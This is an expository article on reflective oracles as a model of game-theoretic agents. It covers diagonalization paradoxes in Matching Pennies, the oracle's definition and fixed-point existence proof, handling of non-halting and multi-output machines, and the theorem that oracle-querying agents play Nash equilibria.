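# Reflective oracles as a model of game-theoretic agents: what they achieve and what they leave out

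## Why agents that predict each other run into paradox

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that can consult the same device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed it in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) as a foundation for game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome also depends on what the others choose. They wanted a theory in which an agent (anything that chooses actions) predicts other agents the same way it predicts the rest of the world. With ordinary programs, this leads to a contradiction.

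### Utility, choice and equilibrium

Decision theory describes an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, doesn't change the preferences they describe. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A bet that yields utility 1 with probability 0.6, and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6, so it is better than a certain utility of 0.5.

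Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a robot that compares two actions by simulating what would happen if its decision-making component output the signal for each one, leaving unchanged everything the signal does not influence. If a second robot runs the same code in the next room, the two will act alike, but the first robot's signal does not cause the second robot's choice, so the causal rule holds that choice fixed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this case contentious in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, because one might also think that the first robot should act as though it controlled both.

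The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player over the combinations of actions they might choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own. In the encyclopedia's first example, a game of pure coordination, Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Both get 1 if they land on up-left or down-right, and 0 otherwise. Up-left and down-right are both Nash equilibria, since either player would lose by switching alone.

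### Two programs play Matching Pennies

Matching Pennies has no such resting place. Two players each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the first player wins a dollar, and if they differ the second player wins it. With 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the payoffs are these (the first player's number comes first):

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
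| **First player: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the exact state of the universe, including the other's source code, when it starts to deliberate. This leaves nothing to be uncertain about, so each program only has to work out what the other will do and choose the best reply.

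Two programs can each have access to the other's source code without contradiction, so the paradox must come from somewhere else. Such access seems impossible at first, because if program A contains the text of program B, and B contains the text of A, then A contains a copy of itself with something added. But by Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, a program doesn't have to store its own text in full. It can store a part and rebuild the whole from it. An English version of the trick is the instruction: write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks, "write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks". Anyone who obeys it produces the instruction itself, because the same words serve as both the command and the material it works on. The same technique lets a programmer write two programs that each have access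 to the other's code.

The paradox comes in two forms, the first of which is an infinite regress. The obvious way for agent A to predict what agent B will do is to run B's code. But if B uses the same method, its code begins by running A's code, which begins by running B's, and so on forever, so neither program halts or makes a move. A time limit would stop the regress, but the program would then have to act without the prediction.

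This regress comes from using simulation to predict. Ann and Bob would also fall into it in the coordination game if each tried to simulate the other, even though that game has two consistent answers. In Matching Pennies, prediction fails even if each program examines its opponent's code without running it and tries to prove what the code will output. Suppose that the first program will play heads. The second predicts this and plays tails. The first predicts that and plays tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that it will play tails also leads to a contradiction. Both programs are deterministic, so each must play one or the other, but neither choice is consistent with both programs predicting correctly.

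The general form of the argument is diagonalization. Imagine a predictor that takes the source code of any program and always returns a definite and correct forecast of its output. Now write a program that submits its own code to the predictor, waits for the forecast and does the opposite. If the forecast is heads, the program plays tails; if the forecast is tails, it plays heads. Either way the forecast is wrong, so no such predictor exists. The argument makes no use of how the predictor works. All it needs is that the forecast is definite and that the program can get hold of it. (The name goes back to proofs in which one writes out an infinite table and reverses every entry on its diagonal, which gives a row that cannot be anywhere in the table.)

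Matching Pennies produces a paradox even if nobody deliberately writes a program to contradict predictions. The first player wins by matching the second player's choice, and the second wins by choosing the opposite of the first. If both predicted correctly and played to win, their choices would have to be both the same and different, so neither heads nor tails can be a correct prediction. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. An ordinary map can be accurate because the territory doesn't change while someone draws it.

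### More computing power does not help

A natural response is to give the players something more powerful than a program. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. The proof is another diagonalization. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and loops forever exactly when the answer is "it halts". Turing also studied machines that can look up these answers using a device called a halting oracle. A player with a halting oracle can handle any opponent that is an ordinary program. The player checks whether the opponent's code halts and, if it does, runs it to the end without getting stuck.

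But the opponent also has a halting oracle, so it is no longer an ordinary program, and the halting oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has one. A stronger oracle could cover machines with the first, but then both players would get the stronger oracle and the same problem would recur. Demski and Garrabrant describe the resulting hierarchy: machines of type B can answer questions about type A, machines of type C about types A and B, and no machine about its own type. A stronger oracle therefore helps a player predict weaker opponents but not equal ones, which a theory of games can hardly leave out.

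The economist Ken Binmore had identified this problem almost thirty years earlier, in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines two machines that exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete designs, before play begins. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict the other, since it knows every detail of the other's design. Binmore grants that a universal machine, one that can run any program, can make such predictions. But he argues that it can't predict its opponents without error while also taking part in the game, and he concludes that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

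Binmore seems right to emphasize taking part. An onlooker can predict a deterministic program without paradox if the forecast doesn't affect the game. The paradox arises only when the forecast helps cause what it predicts. It is less clear that perfect rationality is therefore unattainable. The argument rules out predictors that always give definite answers, but it does not rule out a player who correctly predicts that the other is equally likely to play heads or tails.

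### How classical game theory avoids the problem

Classical game theory avoids this paradox by allowing mixed strategies, in which a player chooses an action with fixed probabilities, say heads 60% of the time and tails 40%. Suppose the second player plays heads with probability *q*. The first player then has an expected utility of *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails. If *q* is above one half, the first player should always play heads, but then the second should always play tails, which makes *q* zero. If *q* is below one half, the first player should always play tails, but then the second should always play heads, which makes *q* one. The first player is indifferent, and so free to mix, only when *q* is exactly one half. By symmetry, the first player must also mix half and half to keep the second indifferent. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and in it neither player gains anything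 from knowing the other's strategy perfectly.

The meaning of the mixing is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two readings. In one, the players actually randomize their choices, as if by flipping a coin. In the other, the probabilities describe the opponents' uncertainty about a choice that may itself be definite. Neither reading fits two deterministic programs with full knowledge of each other, because they have no source of randomness and are assumed to have no uncertainty.

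Giving each program a coin isn't enough either. A program that flips a fair coin and plays the result plays its part in the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, but only because its programmer had already solved the game. Demski and Garrabrant note that programs with coins represent Nash equilibria well enough, but that the trouble returns when the programs are supposed to reach an equilibrium by reasoning about each other. Each runs the other to find its probabilities, and the regress starts again. So in the classical theory the theorist imposes the equilibrium on the players, and no process in their world computes it.

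Fallenstein and colleagues object to how the theorist gets into that position. Stating a problem in game theory requires an explicit list of the relevant players, and the theory then applies special rules to everything on the list. In the real world, they write, players are physical objects, no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds. The list is harmless for someone modelling an auction, since everybody knows who the bidders are. It is a bigger problem for an agent that finds itself in an unfamiliar world and has to work out which of the things around it are making decisions. Special rules for players also fit poorly with physics, which has one set of laws for everything. Demski and Garrabrant share the complaint.

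Epistemic game theory, a research programme that took shape in the 1980s, derives players' behaviour from their beliefs about each other. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, like chance events and natural disasters, and require no special concept of rationality. Fallenstein and colleagues have a very similar aim, to model other agents without special treatment. But the models the encyclopedia describes still start from a game whose players are already listed, and they do not explain how an agent could compute its beliefs about a world that contains other agents computing theirs.

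### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The complaint about the list reflects a more general distinction between two pictures of an agent, which Demski and Garrabrant introduce with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pictures, and he looks for the input with the best result. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, since he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent dualistic, meaning that it stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it.

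Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Even choice is harder to define for her. Her decision is one more fact about the world, and she will take only one action, so it is not obvious what it means to say that another would have been worse.

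AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the best-known formal model of a dualistic agent. It weights all computable environments by their simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it doesn't appear among its own hypotheses. The paradox of Matching Pennies therefore reappears as a limit on what AIXI can model. As MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* explains, AIXI cannot accurately model a game against another instance of AIXI. Each would have to be larger than a world that contains the other.

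Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano see the reflective oracle as a foundation for game theory that needs no special class of players. The oracle may answer at random where a definite answer would make itself wrong. Critics reply that it is not a theory of how agents inside the world are motivated. The two sides disagree on four points. The first is how much the model still supplies from outside the world it describes, now that it needs no list of players. The second is the time and computation that thinking takes, which the model treats as zero. Demski and Garrabrant credit the oracles with a very general solution to one part of the problem, but count this among their major limitations. The third is where utilities come from, since each agent in the model starts with a complete utility function. The fourth is whether agents aim at utility at all, which the critics doubt.

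## How a reflective oracle answers questions about itself

Diagonalization rules out a predictor that gives a definite and correct forecast of every program's output. Fallenstein and colleagues get around this with an oracle that answers whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is greater than a given number. The oracle may answer at random when the probability equals that number.

### The definition

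The programs are oracle machines, which are ordinary programs with two extra instructions. One flips a coin with any rational probability of heads. The other sends a query to the oracle, O, which answers 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is an oracle machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It stands for the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M can also query the oracle, even about itself, because by Kleene's theorem a program can reconstruct its own code. For now, we assume that M halts with probability one and outputs 0 or 1.

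Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle reflective if it meets two conditions for every query (M, p):

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle always answers 0.

Neither condition applies when the probability equals p. The oracle may then always answer 1, always answer 0, or choose between them at random with any probability. So an answer of 1 means the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means it is at most p. Both statements are true when the probability equals p, so the oracle never gives a false answer, even when it answers at random.

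Calls to the oracle are independent, even if they repeat the same query. The probability of the answer 1 for each query therefore describes an oracle completely, and one can picture the oracle as an infinite table of these probabilities. Because the machines consult the table, changing an entry can change what some machines do, which can make other entries wrong, or even the changed entry itself. A reflective oracle is a table in which every entry is right at once.

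### Three machines that consult the oracle about themselves

The liar machine, M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were below 0.5, M would output 1 with probability above 0.5, so the oracle would always have to answer 1 and *x* would be 1, a contradiction. If *x* were above 0.5, M would output 1 with probability below 0.5, so *x* would have to be 0, again a contradiction. Therefore *x* must be 0.5. This value is consistent because M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle may randomise.

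Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin flip. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by ruling out both definite answers, since the machine would output 0 if the oracle always answered 1, and 1 if it always answered 0.

On every run, the liar contradicts the answer it receives, but that answer is about the probability that the liar outputs 1, not its output on that run. If the liar outputs 1 in half of all runs, "at least one half" is true even on a run where it outputs 0.

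The mixture isn't always even. With a threshold of 0.3, the program becomes M = 1 − O(M, 0.3). If M output 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0 and M would always output 1. So M must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, even though its code contains no coin flip. Since M outputs 1 only when the oracle answers 0, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

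A variation shows why the independence of calls matters. Suppose a machine makes the query (M, 0.5) twice, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Both answers are 1 with probability *x*², so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*². By the same reasoning as before, this must equal 0.5, so *x* is the square root of one half, about 0.707. If the oracle repeated its first answer, *x* would be 0.5 again. The example also shows that the oracle's probabilities can be irrational even though every threshold and coin bias in the machines is rational.

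The third machine, M = O(M, 0.5), outputs the oracle's answer, so M outputs 1 with the same probability *x* with which the oracle answers 1. If *x* is 0, M never outputs 1, and the oracle correctly answers 0. If *x* is 1, M always outputs 1, and the oracle correctly answers 1. If *x* is 0.5, the probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may randomise. No other value is consistent. If *x* were 0.6, for example, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which would make *x* equal to 1.

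Each of these solutions extends to a complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to some queries in advance and still find answers to all the others that satisfy the conditions. This M consults the oracle only about (M, 0.5), so any of the three values can be fixed in advance. More than one reflective oracle therefore exists, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another. This will matter when the machines are players in a game with several equilibria.

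### Estimating a probability by repeated queries

One answer gives only a comparison, but a series of them narrows down the probability itself. Suppose that M flips a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and outputs 1 on heads. A program that doesn't know the bias can start at 0.5 and halve the remaining range with each query:

| Threshold in the query | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
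| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | 1 | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 0.71875 | 0 | 0.6875 to 0.71875 |

Five more queries would shrink the range to less than a thousandth.

A search may query the exact probability. If the coin's bias is 0.75, the second query gets a random answer, but the search converges to 0.75 either way. After a 1, it continues above 0.75, where every further answer is 0, and after a 0, it continues below, where every further answer is 1.

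Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the search never runs M and uses only its description, which goes into the queries. This is how the oracle removes the infinite regress of two programs that simulate each other. Each can estimate what the other will do with a few queries, and neither has to wait for the other to finish.

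A program can even imitate M perfectly without running it, using a method from Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor's *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015). The program flips a fair coin before each query in the search. On heads, it makes the query, outputs the answer and stops. On tails, it makes the query, uses the answer to choose the next threshold and continues. It outputs the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. For the 0.7 coin above, the answers begin 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which are the first binary digits of 0.7. The program therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ..., which sums to exactly 0.7. It makes two queries on average, however long M would take to run.

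### Why no machine can test for equality

A reflective oracle can exist only if no program can always decide whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, however finely that probability can be estimated. If such a program existed, someone could write a machine D that applies this test to itself, outputs 1 if the test finds equality, and otherwise flips a fair coin. If D's probability of outputting 1 is 0.5, the test finds equality and D always outputs 1, so the probability is 1. If the probability is anything else, D flips a fair coin, so the probability is 0.5. Both cases are contradictory.

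The definition prevents a machine from reliably testing whether M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. A binary search leaves a range of positive width after any finite number of steps, so it can't separate 0.5 from nearby values. Repeating the query (M, 0.5) sometimes helps. If the answers include both a 1 and a 0, the probability must be exactly 0.5, since a 1 rules out anything lower and a 0 anything higher. But at exactly 0.5 the oracle may also answer 1 every time, as it does when the probability is slightly higher. Wyeth and colleagues likewise attribute the escape from diagonalization to randomisation hiding the exact value.

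To make every answer about itself wrong, a machine would have to behave one way when its probability of outputting 1 is above the threshold, another way when it is below, and in some way that breaks the equality when the two are equal. But the oracle only returns a 0 or a 1, so the machine can't respond differently to equality. When the oracle randomizes its answer at equality, the machine mixes its two ways of behaving, and some mixture puts its probability exactly at the threshold.

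### Why a reflective oracle exists

Finding values that work in three examples doesn't prove that the whole table exists, because there are infinitely many machines, they can consult the oracle about each other in endless loops, and a value that works for one might not work for another. The existence proof treats the table as a fixed point, an assignment of probabilities that stays the same when every machine responds to it. Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, first published the idea for sentences of mathematical logic. In a comment on that post, Christiano said that in March 2013 he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had discussed a version better suited to computer scientists.

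The liar with threshold 0.3 gives the one-dimensional case, which can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability *x* that the oracle answers 1, and the vertical axis shows the probability with which it should answer 1, given how M responds to *x*. When *x* is below 0.7, M outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, so the oracle should always answer 1 and the graph is a flat line at height 1. When *x* is above 0.7, the line is at height 0. At exactly 0.7 the oracle may answer 1 with any probability, so a vertical segment joins the two lines. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the actual and proper probabilities are equal, crosses this segment at height 0.7.

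If the oracle had to give a definite answer at equality, the segment would shrink to one of its ends. The graph would then jump from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal, which corresponds to the liar paradox. For the self-fulfilling machine, the graph stays at 0 until 0.5, rises to 1 there, and meets the diagonal at 0, 0.5 and 1.

To handle all machines at once, Fallenstein and colleagues use two functions. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) stands for the probability that M outputs 1. A choice of both functions is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, and in the proof they look for a suitable list among all possible ones. The set of these lists is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two lists in the set is also in the set. It is also compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of lists has a subsequence that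 converges, entry by entry, to a list in the set.

The next step is to define a correspondence, which assigns to each list a set of permissible reactions. Each reaction is a new pair of functions, query′ and eval′. The rule for query′ is the definition of the oracle: query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is above p, 0 if eval(M) is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.

The rule for eval′ looks only one step ahead. Fallenstein and colleagues count the contents of a machine's memory as part of the machine, so that after one step of computation M has become another machine, N. There are four kinds of step:

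- After an ordinary step of calculation, eval′(M) is eval(N).
- After a coin flip that leads to N with probability *r* and to N′ otherwise, eval′(M) is *r* × eval(N) + (1 − *r*) × eval(N′).
- If M calls the oracle, the rule is the same as for a coin flip, except that the probability of each branch comes from the function query.
- If M halts, eval′(M) is 1 for an output of 1 and 0 for an output of 0.

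The oracle's answers already determine what each machine does, but eval is treated as a separate unknown because a machine's true output probability can jump when the probabilities of those answers change slightly. For example, suppose a machine repeats a query until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. It is certain to output 1 eventually if the oracle answers 1 with probability one in a million, but it never outputs anything if the oracle never answers 1. The one-step rules don't jump, because each is a weighted average that changes gradually with its inputs.

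A fixed point is a list that is one of its own permissible reactions. In such a list, the oracle's answers fit eval by construction, so we only need to show that eval fits the machines. By induction on the number of steps, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within any given time, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within that time. If M is certain to halt, these bounds converge to the same value as the time grows, so eval(M) is exactly the probability that M outputs 1, and the oracle is therefore reflective.

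The fixed point comes from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved for finite-dimensional spaces and Ky Fan extended to infinite-dimensional ones in 1952. The theorem applies to a non-empty, compact, convex set in a suitable space, such as the space of infinite lists of numbers. The correspondence must assign to each point a non-empty, closed and convex set of permissible reactions. Its graph must also be closed, meaning that if a sequence of points converges and a sequence of permissible reactions to them converges too, the limiting reaction is permissible for the limiting point. Under these conditions, at least one point is among its own permissible reactions.

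The sets of reactions qualify because each entry is either a determined number or free to take any value from 0 to 1. If only 0 and 1 were allowed at equality, the set would not be convex. The graph is closed, again because of the rule at equality. If the values of eval(M) in a sequence of lists converge to a number above p, they are eventually all above p, so every reaction from then on has query′(M, p) = 1, and so does the limit. If the values instead approach p from below, the reactions are all 0 and so is their limit. A rule that required the answer 1 at equality would exclude this limit, but the actual rule permits any value there. Benya Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, therefore calls the freedom to randomise at equality crucial.

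Cole Wyeth pointed out a small gap in this type of argument in a comment on *Multibit reflective oracles*. Checking the graph with sequences is valid only if the space has a notion of distance. The space has one because each list has only countably many entries, and Wyeth and colleagues include this step in their version of the proof. A more serious limitation is that Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point but gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues later gave a constructive proof, which produces an oracle that a program can approach by successive guesses.

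### Programs that may never halt

So far, every machine in a query has been certain to halt. No program can check this in general, so an agent that considers many possible machines needs an oracle that can also handle machines that might not halt. The oracle can't report which machines run forever because, as *Multibit reflective oracles* notes, Turing's argument about halting applies to it too.

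Fallenstein and colleagues instead strengthen the second condition. The oracle must still answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, but it must now answer 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. If M is certain to output 0 or 1, this is the same as the old definition, because outputting 0 with probability above 1 − p means outputting 1 with probability below p. If M instead outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2, the oracle must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.3 and 0 for every threshold above 0.5. Neither condition applies to thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

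Definitions differ on what the oracle may do in that gap. Leike and colleagues let it randomise freely throughout the gap. The result of a binary search can then be random even in the limit, and they use its average. Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff, *q*, from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle answers 1 below *q* and 0 above it, and randomises only at *q* itself. Kusum (2026) also adopts this stricter convention in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. The original proof already gives an oracle of this kind, because eval(M) is such a cutoff.

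The cutoff in effect completes the machine. If *q* is 0.4, the oracle treats the machine as one that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, so each output has received half of the missing 0.2. The program that imitates M with coin flips and queries has these output probabilities. It halts with probability one and gives each output at least as often as M does. Leike and colleagues stress that the completion is consistent, meaning that a machine that runs other machines gets the same completion as they do.

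The oracle can divide the missing probability arbitrarily, so reflective oracles vary much more than the self-fulfilling machine suggests. A machine that always runs forever puts no constraint on *q*. Later definitions also let a query include an input for the machine, and the oracle can choose a different cutoff for every input. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that any probability distribution over infinite sequences, even one that no ordinary program can compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. No single oracle makes all of them computable, because there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many machines.

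Leike and colleagues prove that an oracle that handles programs of this kind is not a halting oracle. No single machine can decide which programs halt whichever reflective oracle it is given. The oracle can give the same confident answer about a machine whether that answer reflects the machine's real behaviour or only the way the oracle filled in a missing output.

### More than two possible outputs

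A machine that plays rock, paper, scissors needs three outputs. One can encode them as strings of 0s and 1s and ask the oracle about one bit at a time, including the earlier bits in the machine's input. As *single bit reflective oracles are enough* explains, the oracle then gives the probability of each next bit, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole string.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the definition to any finite set of symbols. A query is now whether a machine outputs a particular symbol with probability above p. Each symbol has its own cutoff, which must be at least the probability that the machine really outputs it, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. With two symbols they always do, because a cutoff of *q* for one leaves 1 − *q* for the other. With three, the oracle could otherwise assign rock, paper and scissors a probability of 0.6 each when a machine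 never halts, which is not a probability distribution. If a machine outputs rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, then acceptable cutoffs are 0.6 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors.

The only real change to the existence proof is that eval(M) becomes a distribution over the symbols instead of a number between 0 and 1. For three symbols, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each corner gives one symbol probability 1. A triangle is convex and compact, and the weighted averages in the one-step rules stay inside it, so the fixed-point theorem still applies. Wyeth and colleagues also allow machines of different types, each with its own set of symbols, so that the players in a game can have different actions. If a machine outputs a symbol that doesn't belong to its type, the oracle treats this as a failure to halt and redistributes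 the probability among the valid symbols.

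## How agents with the oracle come to play a Nash equilibrium

A program with a reflective oracle can choose the better of two actions with a single query. Fallenstein and colleagues build their agent this way. They define the agent without reference to games, but prove that several such agents in the same world play a Nash equilibrium.

### An agent that makes one query

The construction starts with a world program, W, an oracle machine that simulates the agent's environment and outputs a description of what happened, such as how much money the agent received. If the agent is unsure which environment it is in, W picks one at random, using the agent's own probabilities, and then simulates it. A coin flip in W can therefore represent either real chance or the agent's ignorance. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that an oracle machine can simulate the laws of physics. For example, the agent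 could be a pattern inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule, where the rule may call the oracle.

The agent's decision procedure, A, is a program that outputs 0 or 1, and it runs as part of W. In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 if A outputs 1.

To choose between the actions, the agent needs a model of what would follow from each. For an action a, this model is the program W(a), which is W with A's output replaced by a. Everything that the output doesn't influence stays the same, as causal decision theory requires. If A actually takes action a, W(a) is the same as W. In the example, W(0) outputs $20 and W(1) outputs $15.

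The agent also has a utility function, u, which is a table that gives each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. Utilities can be rescaled to fit this range without changing the preferences they describe. Let $20 have utility 1 and $15 have utility 0.75.

The obvious next step would be to run W(0) and W(1) many times and compare the average utilities. But W may contain another agent of the same kind, which would run its own simulations of the first, and the infinite regress would return. The agent instead writes down a machine E, which it never runs:

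E = flip((u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2)

Here flip(p) outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If someone did run E, it would simulate each action once, look up the two utilities and flip a coin whose bias depends on the difference. That difference lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving the result turns it into a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability, and a difference of zero becomes one half. The whole agent is then:

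A = O(E, 1/2)

It queries the oracle on whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and takes the answer as its action.

With $20 and $15, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below one half, so a reflective oracle always answers 0, and the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. An agent that ran E and acted on its output would take the worse action 37.5% of the time. Querying the oracle makes the choice reliable however small the difference in utility is. If $15 had utility 0.99, E would output 1 with probability 0.495, and the agent would still take the $20 every time.

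### Why the agent maximises expected utility

The argument also covers worlds in which an action's outcome is uncertain. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so E outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2, where U(0) and U(1) are the expected utilities of the two actions. Suppose action 1 yields utility 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while action 0 always yields 0.5. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.75 in the 60% of runs where action 1 would yield 1, and with probability 0.25 in the rest. The overall probability is 0.55, which matches the formula's (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2.

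So E outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 is better, and below one half exactly when action 0 is better. The oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2) if it always answers 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the better action whenever there is one. These requirements are the same because the agent's action is the oracle's answer. Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that A maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on (E, 1/2).

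If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent may then act at random without doing any worse. The oracle must be able to randomize to avoid the liar paradox, and in a game this same ability produces mixed strategies.

An agent with more than two actions can compare action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on. In every case the agent makes a fixed number of queries and halts, so another agent's world program can safely contain it.

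### Matching Pennies with the oracle

The same kind of agent can play a game if the world program contains two of them. Let F be a program that takes both agents' actions and outputs what happens. For the first agent, W(a) runs F with a as the first action and the output of the second agent's actual code as the second. For the second agent, W(a) runs F with the output of the first agent's actual code as the first action and a as the second. Each agent has its own comparison machine, E₁ or E₂, and acts on the oracle's answer about that machine.

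E₁ runs the second agent, whose query contains the code of E₂, and E₂ runs the first agent, whose query contains the code of E₁. Kleene's theorem allows this circular reference. It doesn't cause an endless loop, because each agent passes a comparison machine to the oracle without running it.

In Matching Pennies, the first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Let action 0 be heads and action 1 be tails, and let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose tails. The first player's expected utility is *y* from tails and 1 − *y* from heads, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (*y* − (1 − *y*) + 1)/2, which equals *y*. The second player's expected utility is 1 − *x* from tails and *x* from heads, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

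Suppose *y* is above one half. The oracle then always answers 1 to the first player's query, so *x* is 1. E₂ therefore outputs 1 with probability zero, so the oracle always answers 0 to the second player's query and *y* is 0, a contradiction. If *y* is below one half, then *x* is 0, E₂ always outputs 1, and *y* is 1, which is also a contradiction. So *y* is exactly one half. *x* must be one half too, because otherwise the second player's query would have a definite answer and *y* would be 0 or 1.

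Both agents play the equilibrium, and neither has the solution in its code. In this they differ from the program that flips a fair coin because its programmer had already solved the game. Each agent also predicts the other correctly. These agents do what Binmore thought impossible, if perfectly predicting a random choice means assigning it the correct probability.

The probabilities need not be equal. Suppose the first player gets only 0.5 for matching on heads, with everything else unchanged. E₁ now outputs 1 with probability (*y* − 0.5(1 − *y*) + 1)/2 = 0.25 + 0.75*y*, which equals one half when *y* is 1/3. If *y* were higher, the first player would always choose tails and the second would always reply with heads, which would make *y* zero. If *y* were lower, the first player would always choose heads and the second would always reply with tails, which would make *y* 1. So the second player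 must choose tails with probability 1/3.

The first player still plays each action with probability one half, because the second player's payoffs haven't changed and the oracle can mix its answer to the second player's query only if E₂'s probability, 1 − *x*, is exactly one half. Cutting one player's prize therefore changes only the other player's behaviour. This is a familiar oddity of mixed equilibria, in which each player's mixture leaves the other indifferent.

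### The theorem in both directions

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players with two actions each, the probabilities with which the players choose action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all of the players' queries. In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the others' strategies. Each player's world program runs the other players' real code, so it yields the game's expected utilities. The result for a single agent then applies to each player.

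Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for each Nash equilibrium of any such game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. To construct one, we fix the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities, then use the result that we can fix some answers in advance and still complete the rest of the table. The fixed answers meet the oracle's conditions because they form an equilibrium. This includes unwelcome equilibria, such as mutual betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

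The run-offs extend the result to larger games. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent can first compare rock with paper and then compare the winner with scissors. If the opponent plays each action with probability 1/3, every comparison is a tie. The oracle might then break the first tie with equal probability and the second in favor of scissors with probability 1/3, so the agent also plays each action with probability 1/3.

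The theorem relies on every agent having a true world program. All the agents' models come from the same F, so each agent knows the rules of the game and the others' code. An agent with a false model would still maximise expected utility according to that model, but its choice might not be a best response to what the others do.

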